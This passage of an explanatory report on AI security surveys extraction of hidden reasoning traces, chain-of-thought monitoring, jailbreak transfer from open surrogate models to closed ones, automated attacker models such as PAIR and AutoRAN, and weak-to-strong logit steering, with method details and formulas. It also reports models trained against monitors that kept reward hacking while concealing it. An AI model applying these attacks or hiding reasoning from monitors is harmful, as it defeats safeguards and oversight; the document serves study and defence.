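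The rules against changing earlier messages apply to every API account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only to new accounts on several other models. In its support article *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic says it made the change to protect against distillation and acknowledges that editing a conversation has legitimate uses.

None of these measures can hide the reasoning from the model that has to continue it. The server must decrypt the block for that model, so an attacker can always try to get the model to repeat the decrypted text.

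### Persuading a model to reveal its own trace

People were already extracting hidden reasoning by hand in 2024, when Gray Swan ran a contest to do this with o1-preview and o1-mini. An attempt succeeded if the model's output included its hidden trace. On October 31, one participant succeeded against both models within a nine-minute span. Gray Swan's *Revealing Hidden CoT Leaderboard* records that 11 people succeeded against o1-preview, in 4,258 requests from all participants, and 10 against o1-mini, in 7,903 requests. That is about 390 requests per successful participant for o1-preview and 790 for o1-mini.

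These figures probably understate how vulnerable the models were. They count people rather than extractions, so they miss repeated successes by one person. Gray Swan also banned automated tools, and it paid $100 to each of the first five people to break each model, so later participants had little incentive. Wu and colleagues cite the contest as evidence that hiding a trace doesn't fully protect it, and suggest that automated attacks could do better.

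*EchoCoT* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later automated the extraction of reasoning from the target model itself. It recovered long traces from five Google and Anthropic models, and many of the traces were close to the lengths the providers reported.

Providers can train models to refuse such requests and filter their output for copied reasoning. Several recent Claude models may decline to repeat their reasoning in a reply, and the API labels the refusal "reasoning_extraction". But attackers can look for jailbreaks that defeat this safeguard, as they can with any other.

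An attacker seeking harmful instructions still finds a hidden trace harder to exploit than a visible one. The attacker must get the model to reason about the harmful subject and then to reveal that reasoning, and the provider can block either step.

### Rebuilding a trace from the answer

A rival developer may not need the real trace. Zhang and colleagues trained an "inversion model" on questions, answers and visible traces from another reasoning model, teaching it to write a plausible trace from a question and answer, with or without a summary. They then used it to generate traces from the answers and summaries of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, and trained a student model on them. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 52.4% on a math test after training on the generated traces, compared with 16.4% after training on the answers and summaries alone.

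The rebuilt traces didn't have to match the real ones to be useful for training student models. The team could compare the two on DeepSeek-R1, whose traces are public. When the inversion model was trained on a much weaker model's traces, its rebuilt traces scored about 53 out of 100 for word overlap with the real ones. In some cases, students learned more from the rebuilt traces than from the real ones, perhaps because the rebuilt traces left out dead ends.

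Rebuilding hidden traces works for copying because any valid reasoning from a math problem to its solution can teach a student model. A jailbreaker usually wants the specific information that the answer leaves out. If a model reasons about a weapon and then refuses, the refusal contains none of the technical steps, so the inversion model could supply them only if it already knew them or made them up. A rebuilt trace also wouldn't reliably show why the model refused. Hiding traces may therefore prevent jailbreaks better than it prevents copying, although Anthropic gives copying as the reason for its recent restrictions.

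### Hiding, monitoring and outside scrutiny

Training models to keep harmful content out of their reasoning would make a leaked trace less dangerous, but also less useful for monitoring. OpenAI argued in 2024 that monitoring works only if the model is free to express its reasoning unaltered, so the company couldn't train the trace to comply with its policies. It didn't want to show users a trace without that training, so it hid the trace from them.

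Later research supports the concern about monitoring. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. One use is to detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a task to score highly without doing what the developer intended. OpenAI points out that a person can't realistically check more than 10,000 lines of complex code for reward hacking by hand.

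Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, summarize an earlier experiment by Baker and colleagues in which models trained against a monitor of their reasoning traces continued reward hacking but concealed it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, warn that the ability to monitor traces may be fragile and recommend that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

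Publishing traces could encourage the kind of training Korbak's team warns about. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* attributes this concern to OpenAI. If customers can read every trace, a company has a strong reason to remove anything offensive or alarming, even if this teaches the model to keep such thoughts out of the text. If the company hides the traces, it can leave them unaltered and have its classifiers and staff read them.

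The disadvantage of hiding traces is that outsiders can't measure how often a commercial model's reasoning contains dangerous material or check whether the company's monitors catch it, so they have to trust the company. Wu's team, for example, measured the risk of exposed reasoning only in open-weight models. Customers also lose information that could help them find mistakes. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison called OpenAI's decision to hide traces a big step backwards because it hid key details of how a model had handled his prompts.

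Privacy is another argument for disclosure. People who post a session online can remove passwords from the visible text, but they can't check the encrypted reasoning for copies. Panfilov and colleagues found that these copies were often made during the cleanup itself, when a user asked the model to remove private details and the model listed them in its hidden reasoning.

The researchers think that, on safety grounds alone, letting users read unedited traces seems preferable, since many more people could then notice problems. They suggest that providers consider no longer encrypting older models' traces. This would harm the provider's business less, but an older model's traces might help someone attack a newer one, as o1's displayed steps helped with attacking o3-mini.

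Showing a model's reasoning also reveals less than it appears to. Baherwani's team had 13 models answer without writing out any reasoning, but inserted irrelevant filler before the answer, such as a fixed list of animal names. Many models became more accurate, by up to 13 percentage points, apparently because they were doing useful computation that the text didn't show. The tasks were artificial, and the team doesn't claim that models could use this to evade a monitor in practice.

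### Summaries

A summary is a compromise between publishing a trace and hiding it. It can explain roughly how a model reached its answer while leaving out dangerous details and most of what a competitor would want to copy. Since a separate model writes the summary, the provider can adjust what it includes without retraining the reasoning model or applying training pressure to the trace.

However, a summary can misrepresent the reasoning. In one of Panfilov and colleagues' examples, Claude Opus 4.8 solved a geometry problem from a 2025 math competition. The summary described an orderly derivation from the lengths and angles, but in the decoded trace the model recognized the problem and stated the correct answer before trying to solve it. Some of OpenAI's decoded traces were so terse and garbled that a fluent summary would misrepresent them.

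The researchers report many unfaithful summaries but don't give a rate, and decoder errors could explain some of the differences. A user who sees only the summary can't detect such a mismatch, so summaries are better for explaining an answer than for checking whether a model is behaving safely. To allow safety checks, a provider could give vetted outside researchers the raw traces under an agreement. Anthropic made a similar offer in 2025, when it invited customers to request raw traces.

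## Jailbreaks developed on open models and reused against closed ones

Providers that hide reasoning traces and token probabilities deprive attackers of feedback they could use to improve a jailbreak. Attackers can get similar feedback by developing the jailbreak on a downloaded open-weight model, which researchers call a surrogate. They then try it on the closed model they want to break, called the target. If the jailbreak also works there, researchers say it transfers.

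An attacker who develops a jailbreak on an open model can fail thousands of times without risking an account, and the closed model's provider sees only the last few requests. However, the jailbreak works on the closed model only if the two models share a weakness.

### Gradient-based jailbreaks

The best-known method of this kind, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), has the same goal as the random search that Andriushchenko and colleagues ran on GPT-4 Turbo. It looks for a short string of tokens, or suffix, that makes the surrogate most likely to begin its reply with a chosen, agreeable opening. If *x* is the request with its suffix and *t*<sub>1</sub>, …, *t*<sub>*T*</sub> are the tokens of the chosen opening, the search tries to minimize

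−Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log *p*(*t*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*, *t*<sub><*i*</sub>)

Fine-tuning reduces the same kind of loss by changing the weights, whereas GCG changes only the prompt. At each step, GCG uses gradients to estimate how replacing each token of the suffix would affect the loss, and keeps the replacement that lowers it most. The suffixes often look like gibberish because the loss doesn't measure readability.

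A suffix that works for one request on one surrogate may depend on quirks of both. The attacker can find a more general suffix by searching for one that lowers the total loss across many requests and several surrogates. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) explains that gradient methods usually require all the surrogates to tokenize text the same way, which limits how varied the surrogates can be. Its method avoids this restriction by using random search.

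### Early success and later failures

Zou and colleagues introduced GCG in 2023 and reported that its suffixes also worked on commercial chatbots. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their results: prompts developed on two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, succeeded more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 and more than 45% on GPT-4 and Claude 1. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, so it may have been an unusually good surrogate for OpenAI's models.

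Later studies found transfer much less reliable. In 2024, Meade and colleagues published *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, and Schaeffer and colleagues reported failing to find image jailbreaks that transfer between models. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) cite both papers in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* and call transfer inconsistent and unpredictable, especially to models with heavy safety training.

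Refinements of GCG still work on older models but have made little progress on newer ones. A suffix that *TAO-Attack* (2026) optimized on Vicuna succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its success rates on GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2 Flash were low. *SALSA* (2026) trained a program to write suffixes, using examples that had worked on three open models. It reached a 45% success rate on GPT-4o, 23 percentage points higher than the best earlier method in the comparison. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the earlier method's results varied sharply with the choice of surrogate models.

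Image attacks show a similar pattern. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) developed an adversarial image on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on two leading closed models from 2025. GPT-5's rate of harmful answers rose only from 24% to 26%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 30% to 20%. The researchers suggest that the Qwen model was too small, since the closed models are probably at least ten times larger.

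### Why some jailbreaks transfer

Angell and colleagues looked for conditions that predict whether a jailbreak transfers between models. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, sent the resulting 10,329 prompts to 20 open-weight models and scored ten replies to each prompt with StrongREJECT. They defined a jailbreak's "strength" as its average score on the surrogate model, and counted the jailbreak as successful on the target model if at least one of the ten replies scored 0.5 or higher.

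They also measured how similarly two models represent text. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they listed the 100 other prompts that each model represented most similarly. They scored the two models' similarity by dividing the number of pairings on both models' lists by the number on either list. If each pair of lists had 50 prompts in common, the similarity would be 50/150, or about 0.33. Values above 0.5 were rare.

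When two models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength on one was always a good predictor of whether it would work on the other. For less similar models, it was a good predictor only some of the time. This doesn't show that jailbreaks transfer more often between similar models, because a robust target could resist most jailbreaks even if the few successes were easy to predict.

A second experiment gives better evidence that similarity increases transfer. Angell and colleagues trained surrogates to imitate a target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixing in each surrogate's own refusals to preserve its safety training. In the largest of three model pairs, this raised the similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong on the surrogate then worked better on the target, whether they came from the original collection or from GCG searches on the newly trained surrogate.

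An attacker could prepare such a surrogate without sending the target a single harmful request, so a misuse classifier would have nothing to flag. The provider might still notice the thousands of harmless requests, since a competitor would send similar ones to distill the model. Measures against distillation could therefore make transfer attacks harder. But all the targets in this experiment were open-weight models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the method works on a current flagship closed model.

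An older explanation for why jailbreaks transfer is that developers leave similar gaps in refusal training. If two companies train their models mainly on plainly worded English requests, both models may fail to recognize the same request in a rare language or a code. Angell and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because training only on harmless answers increased transfer. They attribute transfer to a deeper flaw in how models represent text.

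The two explanations are compatible. Refusal training has to generalize from examples to new requests, and it probably generalizes in similar ways in models that represent text similarly. Those models would then have the same gaps even if their developers had used different examples. Angell and colleagues conclude that training more safeguards into the weights won't solve the problem, and recommend external classifiers such as Anthropic's.

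Optimizing a prompt too closely for its surrogate may also make it less general. In a small test of 15 GCG suffixes, *AnchorRep* (2026) found that those with a high remaining loss worked on 71.3% of other requests, compared with 46.3% for those with a low loss. *JailBound* (2026) suggests that the same happens between models, because its most aggressively optimized prompts transferred less well than another set. These results are compatible with the finding about strength, because Angell and colleagues measured how harmful and helpful whole replies were, while GCG's loss measures only how likely the chosen opening is.

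Defenders can also use transfer to detect jailbreaks. Cai and colleagues have small models draft answers to each request before the main model sees it, and a classifier then reads the drafts. If a jailbreak also works on the small models, the classifier can detect it from their drafts. Compared with a classifier that reads only the request, this method reduced the rate of missed jailbreaks by an average of 32.4%, though the benefit varied greatly between tests.

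### Attacks on newer closed models

Some 2026 attacks transferred much better than GCG. Lin, Niu and colleagues (*Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models*, 2026) used the open-weight model Qwen3-8B as their surrogate and read its attention, which is not available through any API. They first examined 100 jailbreak attempts, 42 of them successful. In the successful ones, the model tended to attend less to harmful words in the prompt and more to those in its own reasoning.

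The team turned this pattern into a score and trained a small program to raise it by choosing among 17 ways of rewriting a prompt. Another language model did the rewriting, so the prompts were readable. The team then sent prompts that had worked on Qwen3-8B to two closed models. The table compares this attack with GCG and with H-CoT, the attack that imitates a model's reasoning.

| Attack | Success on Qwen3-8B | Transfer to o4-mini | Transfer to Gemini 2.5 Flash |
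|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 21.3% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| H-CoT | 90.7% | 43.3% | 44.7% |
| Attention-guided | 96.0% | 64.0% | 71.3% |

GCG's low transfer rates probably reflect its weakness on Qwen3-8B as well as poor transfer. Providers can also easily detect its gibberish with a perplexity filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns very low probability. In tests on open models, however, this filter caught none of the successful attention-guided prompts.

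The results for the attention-guided attack don't show that it would work on a well-defended flagship model. Both targets were smaller, cheaper models from 2025, and the requests came from the familiar AdvBench collection. Lin and colleagues don't report which filters the providers were running. When they added a public classifier, Llama Guard 3, to Qwen3-8B, the attack's success rate fell from 96.0% to 71.6%, but they didn't test the attack against a classifier like Anthropic's. Chain-of-Thought Hijacking, which used feedback from the target itself, succeeded more often on o4-mini, although on different requests. Transfer may be most useful to attackers who can't make many failed attempts on the target.

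*Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models in September and October 2026. Image jailbreaks developed on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded 41.9% of the time on GPT-5.6 and 47.1% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An older attack that writes the harmful text into an image succeeded 17.3% and 19.7% of the time. Both targets had been leading models a few months earlier, so these results are better evidence about flagship models than the tests on o4-mini.

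However, the method is only partly a transfer attack. Besides the surrogate, it uses small classifiers that predict how the target will respond, and training them requires collecting the target's responses. The test also covers mild topics. Some of the highest success rates on GPT-5.6 were for financial advice (59.8%) and legal opinions (56.1%), which a provider has little reason to guard with classifiers. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol in its tests on weapons and cyber threats.

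In *JailBound*, prompts developed on Qwen2.5-14B transferred least well to closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic and somewhat better to Gemini models. Either classifiers or better refusal training might explain this.

### Attack methods designed by AI agents

AI agents can also improve the search methods themselves. *Claudini* (2026) gave agents more than 30 published attack methods and a fixed computing budget for each test. The agents, mostly running on Claude Opus 4.6, repeatedly wrote a new method, tested it and used the result to design the next one.

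One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The agents developed their methods on a single harmful request, and the researchers then tested those methods on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The best new method got the classifier to label 80% of these requests safe, compared with 47.5% for the best published method.

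In another experiment, the agents practiced on three small, unrelated models, trying only to make each one output random strings of tokens. The researchers then used the best resulting method for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model specially trained to resist it. The method succeeded in all 50 tests, while the best earlier method succeeded 82% of the time.

Only the search method transferred from the small models to the large one. The researchers still needed the large model's gradients to produce each attack, and neither target was a closed model. *Claudini* therefore doesn't show that finished prompts transfer to commercial systems. The method matters more for companies that protect their products with a public classifier, because an attacker can download an identical copy and search for ways past it. The attacker's prompt would still have to work on the model behind the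 classifier.

The agents mostly recombined and tuned existing ideas. When Claude Opus 4.6 started with only GCG, its best loss on one task was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full set of methods. But the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 independently arrived at the same main idea as Claude Opus 4.6, so an attacker may not need a closed model to do this kind of research.

### Open siblings as surrogates

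Some companies release both open-weight and closed models, such as Google's Gemma and Gemini, or OpenAI's gpt-oss and its closed GPT models. A company's open and closed models may share training data or methods, so if similarity increases transfer, the open model could be a better surrogate for the closed one than an unrelated model would be. Releasing it might then make the closed model easier to attack, even if the open model isn't dangerous by itself.

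The clearest evidence that related models share weaknesses comes from models with a common parent. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned each of eight open models on five harmless tasks. GCG prompts developed on the parent transferred better to the fine-tuned versions than prompts developed on an unrelated model. Average success rates for prompts developed on the parent ranged from 9.4% to 39.6%. The team's own method, which steers prompts toward features that predict transfer, raised this range to 62.6–89.0%.

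Jailbreak reuse is a direct concern for companies that fine-tune an open model and sell access to the result, because an attacker can download the parent model and develop jailbreaks on it. The concern applies less clearly to gpt-oss and OpenAI's closed models, since two models from the same company may have been built quite differently, while a fine-tuned model starts with its parent's weights. Even fine-tuned models don't always share their parent's weaknesses. *Snare* (2026) found that GCG-style suffixes never worked on fine-tuned versions of the models used to develop them, although that fine-tuning may have been part of a defense.

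*New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (Xiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence about whether jailbreaks transfer between models. Attacks on two closely related image models succeeded on 16.7% and 34.3% of requests, and 38.9% of requests succeeded against at least one of them. If the successes had been independent, that figure would have been about 45%, so the attacks tended to succeed on the same requests. For four models from different families, the combined rate was 75.0%, proportionally closer to the 82% that independence would predict. But the team made a separate attack for each model, so the overlap may only mean that some requests were easier than others.

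In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing jailbreaks developed on the open siblings of closed models. They trained a small model to carry out jailbreak conversations against gpt-oss-20b or Gemma 3 27B, then tested it on closed models from the same companies. Another attacker, trained against both gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.1 8B, succeeded within five attempts on 96.7% of requests to GPT-4o and 93.1% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro. It did better on Gemini than the attacker trained against Gemma, Gemini's open sibling.

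The strength and variety of the models an attacker practices on may matter more than which company made them. An attacker that had practiced only on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 42% of the time on two other open models, while one that had practiced on the better-defended gpt-oss-20b succeeded 72% of the time. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found that larger open models were better practice targets and that attacks developed on weaker models often failed on stronger ones. In *JailBound*, prompts developed on Qwen2.5-14B transferred about equally well to Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family (41.9%), and to the unrelated Llama 3.1 8B (41.2%). Strong refusal training may therefore make an open model a better practice target for attacks on closed models, whether those belong to the same developer or a competitor.

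In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI lists two questions about harmful fine-tuning and advances in biological capabilities that it investigated beyond its standard capability tests. Neither covers whether attackers could use the model as a surrogate to develop jailbreaks for closed models, though OpenAI may have considered this separately. Before releasing an open model, a developer could test for this risk by developing jailbreaks on it and, with the same effort, on the best open models already available. It would then try both sets on its closed models with their classifiers switched on. If the new model's jailbreaks worked no better, its release would add little to what attackers can already do. If they worked much better, the developer could use them to strengthen the closed models before releasing the open one.

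## Weaker models that write attacks or steer a stronger model's output

Besides practicing on a weaker model, an attacker can use it against a stronger one in two ways. The weaker model can write messages to the stronger model and revise them after each refusal, which requires only API access. It can also shift the stronger model's next-token probabilities toward a harmful answer, which requires control over how the stronger model generates text. In both cases, the attacker hopes for a better answer than the weaker model could give alone.

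### PAIR

In 2023, researchers automated the trial and error of a human jailbreaker with a method called PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement). Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, describe a loop with three models:

1. An attacker model receives a harmful goal and writes a prompt meant to get the target to fulfill it. Its instructions suggest an approach, such as role-play, a logical argument or an appeal to authority.
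2. The target answers the prompt without seeing any earlier attempts.
3. A judge model decides whether the answer counts as a jailbreak.
4. If it doesn't, the attacker model reads the answer and the verdict, notes what to improve and writes a new prompt.

The team ran 30 of these loops for each request, with up to three attempts in each, so the target received at most 90 prompts, compared with about 256,000 queries per request for GCG, the gradient-based search. The attacker model was Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model weaker than several of its targets. It succeeded on 88% of 100 requests against Vicuna, 73% against Gemini Pro, 51% against GPT-3.5 and 48% against GPT-4, but only 4% against Llama 2 7B, 3% against Claude Instant 1.2 and none against Claude 2.1.

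The true jailbreak rates may be higher, because the judge, Llama Guard, missed 47% of the jailbreaks in a sample that people had labeled. But these misses can't explain why Llama 2 7B, one of the smallest targets, resisted much better than GPT-4. Llama 2's developer had trained it to refuse very readily.

### Reasoning models as attackers

Safety-trained models often refuse to help attack another model. *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (2025) gets around this by jailbreaking the attacker first. It reports that a jailbroken model could jailbreak a copy of itself, and that reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet made especially strong attackers.

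Later that year, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) found in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* that a system prompt could be enough to make a reasoning model jailbreak other models. They instructed four reasoning models to extract answers to 70 harmful requests from nine targets, then left them to plan and conduct the conversations. Each conversation began with "Hi!" and lasted ten turns. Unlike in PAIR, the target saw the whole conversation, so the attacker could build rapport and escalate gradually. Three judge models scored the replies from 0 to 5, and only a 5, meaning detailed instructions that a layperson could follow, counted as a success.

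The study's headline success rate is 97.14% (68 of 70 requests). This counts a request as broken if any of the 36 pairings of attacker and target succeeded, so the rates for single targets are more informative.

| Target | Requests broken, pooling the four attackers |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71.4% |
| GPT-4o | 61.4% |
| o4-mini | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.9% |
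| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.9% |

When the researchers sent the requests directly, even DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring harmful answer only 4.3% of the time. The conversations clearly helped the attackers, but also gave them many more chances.

Results varied as much between attackers as between targets. Across all nine targets, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of the requests and Grok 3 Mini on 87%, but Qwen3 235B succeeded on only 13%. Qwen3 often revealed its plan to the target, or lost track of its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. The attackers mostly used tactics that the system prompt had suggested, and Hagendorff and colleagues saw little additional creativity, so some of the skill came from the people who wrote the prompt.

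### AutoRAN

A much smaller attacker can also succeed with a well-designed procedure. *AutoRAN* (Liang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 with its refusals removed. The small model first sketches how it would carry out the harmful request. It then puts the sketch into a template, such as a proposal for an educational course, so that the target starts working on the task instead of considering whether it should. H-CoT also imitates reasoning about how to do a task, but in *AutoRAN* a program writes the imitation.

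The small model then adapts to the reply. If the target refuses without explanation, the program tries another template. If the target's visible reasoning mentions a concern, the small model adds a justification that addresses it. If the answer is too vague, the small model makes the request more explicit. Each attempt starts a new conversation, and the program stops after ten attempts.

The small model scored its own attack as successful on all 154 test requests against o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usually at the first attempt. Llama Guard classified 62% to 96% of the replies as unsafe, depending on the target and test set. Some replies outlined a method without producing the full text requested, and stricter judges gave these lower scores.

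Liang and colleagues also ran the same attack with the target's reasoning visible and hidden, a direct comparison that few studies make. On 50 HarmBench requests, hiding the reasoning lowered the success rate from 100% to 96% against o4-mini (two requests) and from 92% to 86% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet (three requests). The average number of attempts rose from 1.60 to 1.82 and from 1.76 to 1.98, respectively. Most attacks succeeded before the small model had any reasoning to read, so the test left little room for a larger effect. Visible reasoning might help the attacker more against a target that usually refuses.

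A strict safety system prompt cut the attack's success rate against Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 96% to 8%, but the model's refusals of harmless requests rose from 9.6% to 22.1%. A second defense, training Qwen3-8B on attacks that used four of the templates, cut the success rate for those templates from 100% to between 6% and 10%. With four new templates, the attack still succeeded 86% to 92% of the time, so the model had mostly learned to recognize the old ones.

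### Capability gaps between attacker and target

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested how much the attacker's ability matters by running more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. They fine-tuned 22 open-weight models on almost 1,500 harmful examples so that none would refuse to attack. The 29 targets also included closed models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For each pairing, they tried PAIR and three similar methods on 50 HarmBench requests, with up to 25 attempts per request, and kept the best method's success rate.

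The team measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. Attackers with higher scores succeeded more often, and targets with higher scores usually resisted better. To combine the two effects, the team converted every score to log-odds, logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and defined the capability gap as

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

The gap is zero when the scores are equal and negative when the target is stronger. For each target, the team fitted a straight line relating the gap to the log-odds of success:

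logit(success rate) = *k*δ + *b*

The median line across most of the targets had *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79. By this formula, an attacker that scores 60% on the exam would succeed about 65% of the time against a target that scores 40%, 31% against one that also scores 60%, 12% against one at 75%, and 4% against one at 85%.

The curve for Qwen2.5 targets also closely matched the results for reasoning models from OpenAI and Google, which the team hadn't used to fit the curve. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that an attacker of fixed ability, such as a person, will become less effective as targets improve. But they also conclude that each stronger open-weight model makes existing systems easier to attack, so the providers of those systems should test them again.

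Attack success correlated most strongly with scores on the exam's social science questions. The team suggests that attackers benefit from understanding people and being persuasive, though the correlation is only indirect evidence.

The rule has clear exceptions. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted, probably because of unusually heavy safety training. In the other direction, AutoRAN's 8-billion-parameter attacker jailbroke o3 almost every time, which may be because its templates supply a technique that the small model didn't have to invent. Among the four methods in the capability study, the better ones also remained effective at larger capability gaps.

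Training a model specifically to attack could have a similar effect, because its exam score would understate its skill at attacking. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey since updated, summarizes a 2025 study in which trained attackers with only 1 billion parameters jailbroke much larger models. However, Panfilov and colleagues note that attackers trained on one target often do poorly against newer ones.

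*LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the target's safety training can matter more than the attacker's ability. In its experiment, one model spent five turns trying to persuade another to write essays denying established facts, such as evolution or the Holocaust. Against Qwen3.5-397B, an old 7-billion-parameter attacker succeeded 10% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 40% of the time. Three Qwen3.5 attackers, with 4, 35 and 397 billion parameters, all succeeded 27% or 28% of the time, even though the largest was about a hundred times the size of the smallest.

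Changing the target had a much larger effect. When the team replaced Qwen3.5-397B with the older Qwen2.5-7B, every attacker's average success rate rose to at least 78%. But when they replaced it with Qwen3.5-4B, a small but recent model, no attacker's rate rose by more than 9 percentage points. Nogueira and colleagues attribute the difference to newer refusal training.

These figures come from only ten conversations per topic and pairing, and some attempts failed because the attacker model itself refused. For example, the Qwen3.5 attackers' messages never included a request for the essay denying the Holocaust. The topics are also far from weapons or hacking, where providers concentrate their safeguards. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most susceptible to persuasion of the three main targets, although Anthropic's models do well in tests on more dangerous subjects.

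### Attacker models against current flagships

Automated attackers have had limited success against the best-defended models of 2026. In a June study by the Italian research institute AI4I (2026), the strongest attack that adapted to the target's replies jailbroke Claude Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of harmful requests and Claude Fable 5 on 6.1%. It needed only one or two revisions and no human expert. Fixed disguises, such as encoding the request, almost never worked.

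*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but its test left out adaptive attacks. Even without that difference, the two results would be compatible, because an attack that works on 6% of requests is far from universal. Such an attack could still be enough for someone who needs only one answer and can try several wordings.

Studies of prompt injection, which use similar attacker models, suggest that training against weak models prepares an attacker poorly for strong ones. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) tested an attacker trained against both an undefended 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a frontier target, and it never succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna or GPT-5.6 Terra, even with ten attempts. Another attacker trained first against GPT-5-nano and then against GPT-5.6 Terra, but its success rates stayed below 2%. Adding a target of intermediate difficulty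 worked better, so that the attacker succeeded often enough to keep learning.

Stronger models also make better attackers in these tests. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) had several models, including GLM-5.3, attack Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon without seeing its reasoning. As an attacker, Gemini 4 Argon was better than the weaker models at making the planted action look like a necessary part of the user's task, and at rewording it to avoid suspicion. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's specially trained attacker of the same name also devised an attack that its target treated as its own reasoning.

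An old or very small model is therefore unlikely to jailbreak a current flagship unless someone has given it an effective technique. But attackers don't have to use a weak model, since the best open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones. Closed models may also cooperate with attackers. In the essay experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 made the requested opening move in 97% of the conversations where it played the attacker. A provider can't count on its model being much more capable than the attacker's, so it still needs classifiers and account bans.

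### Combining the probabilities of three models

A small model can also steer a large one without writing any prompts. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, combined a large, safe target with two small models: a safe one and a copy of it that they had fine-tuned to answer harmful requests. At each step, all three models calculate probabilities for the next token. Comparing the two small models shows how much the harmful fine-tuning raised or lowered the probability of each token. The attack makes a similar change to the large model's probabilities:

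*P*<sub>new</sub> = (1/*Z*) × *P*<sub>strong</sub> × (*P*<sub>weak unsafe</sub> / *P*<sub>weak safe</sub>)<sup>α</sup>

The exponent α sets the strength of the change, and dividing by *Z* makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The table shows an invented example with α = 1, in which the next token must begin either a refusal or a compliant answer.

| | Refuse | Comply |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 0.95 | 0.05 |
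| Weak unsafe model | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Weak safe model | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Weak unsafe ÷ weak safe | 0.11 | 9 |
| Strong model × ratio | 0.106 | 0.45 |
| After normalization | 0.19 | 0.81 |

The chance that the strong model begins to comply rises from 5% to 81%. With α = 1.5, the setting used for the main results, it would rise to 97%.

Because refusal training is shallow, the small models mainly influence the opening of the answer. After that, they largely agree, so the ratio of their probabilities approaches 1 and the large model writes most of the content. The method works like prefilling, but the attacker doesn't have to write an opening for each request.

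The team tested the attack on five open-weight models, with small models of 7 billion parameters. The table shows success rates on AdvBench.

| Target | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1.3% | 99.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.2% | 99.2% |
| Baichuan2 13B | 67.7% | 99.2% |
| Vicuna 13B | 85.0% | 100% |
| InternLM 20B | 92.1% | 100% |

The two Llama results are the most informative, since the other models already answered most of the requests. The small unsafe Llama model complied with 96.5% of the requests by itself, so adding the large model can raise the success rate only slightly, but it makes the answers more harmful. GPT-4 gave the small model's answers an average harmfulness score of 3.47 and the steered 70-billion-parameter model's answers 4.07. Without the attack, the large model scored 1.00.

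Replacing the fine-tuned unsafe model with a base model, which has had no safety training, made the attack much less effective. It succeeded on only 35.7% of requests to Llama 2 70B. Shrinking the small models to 1.3 billion parameters mattered less, and the attack still succeeded 74% of the time.

### The attack as a forecasting problem

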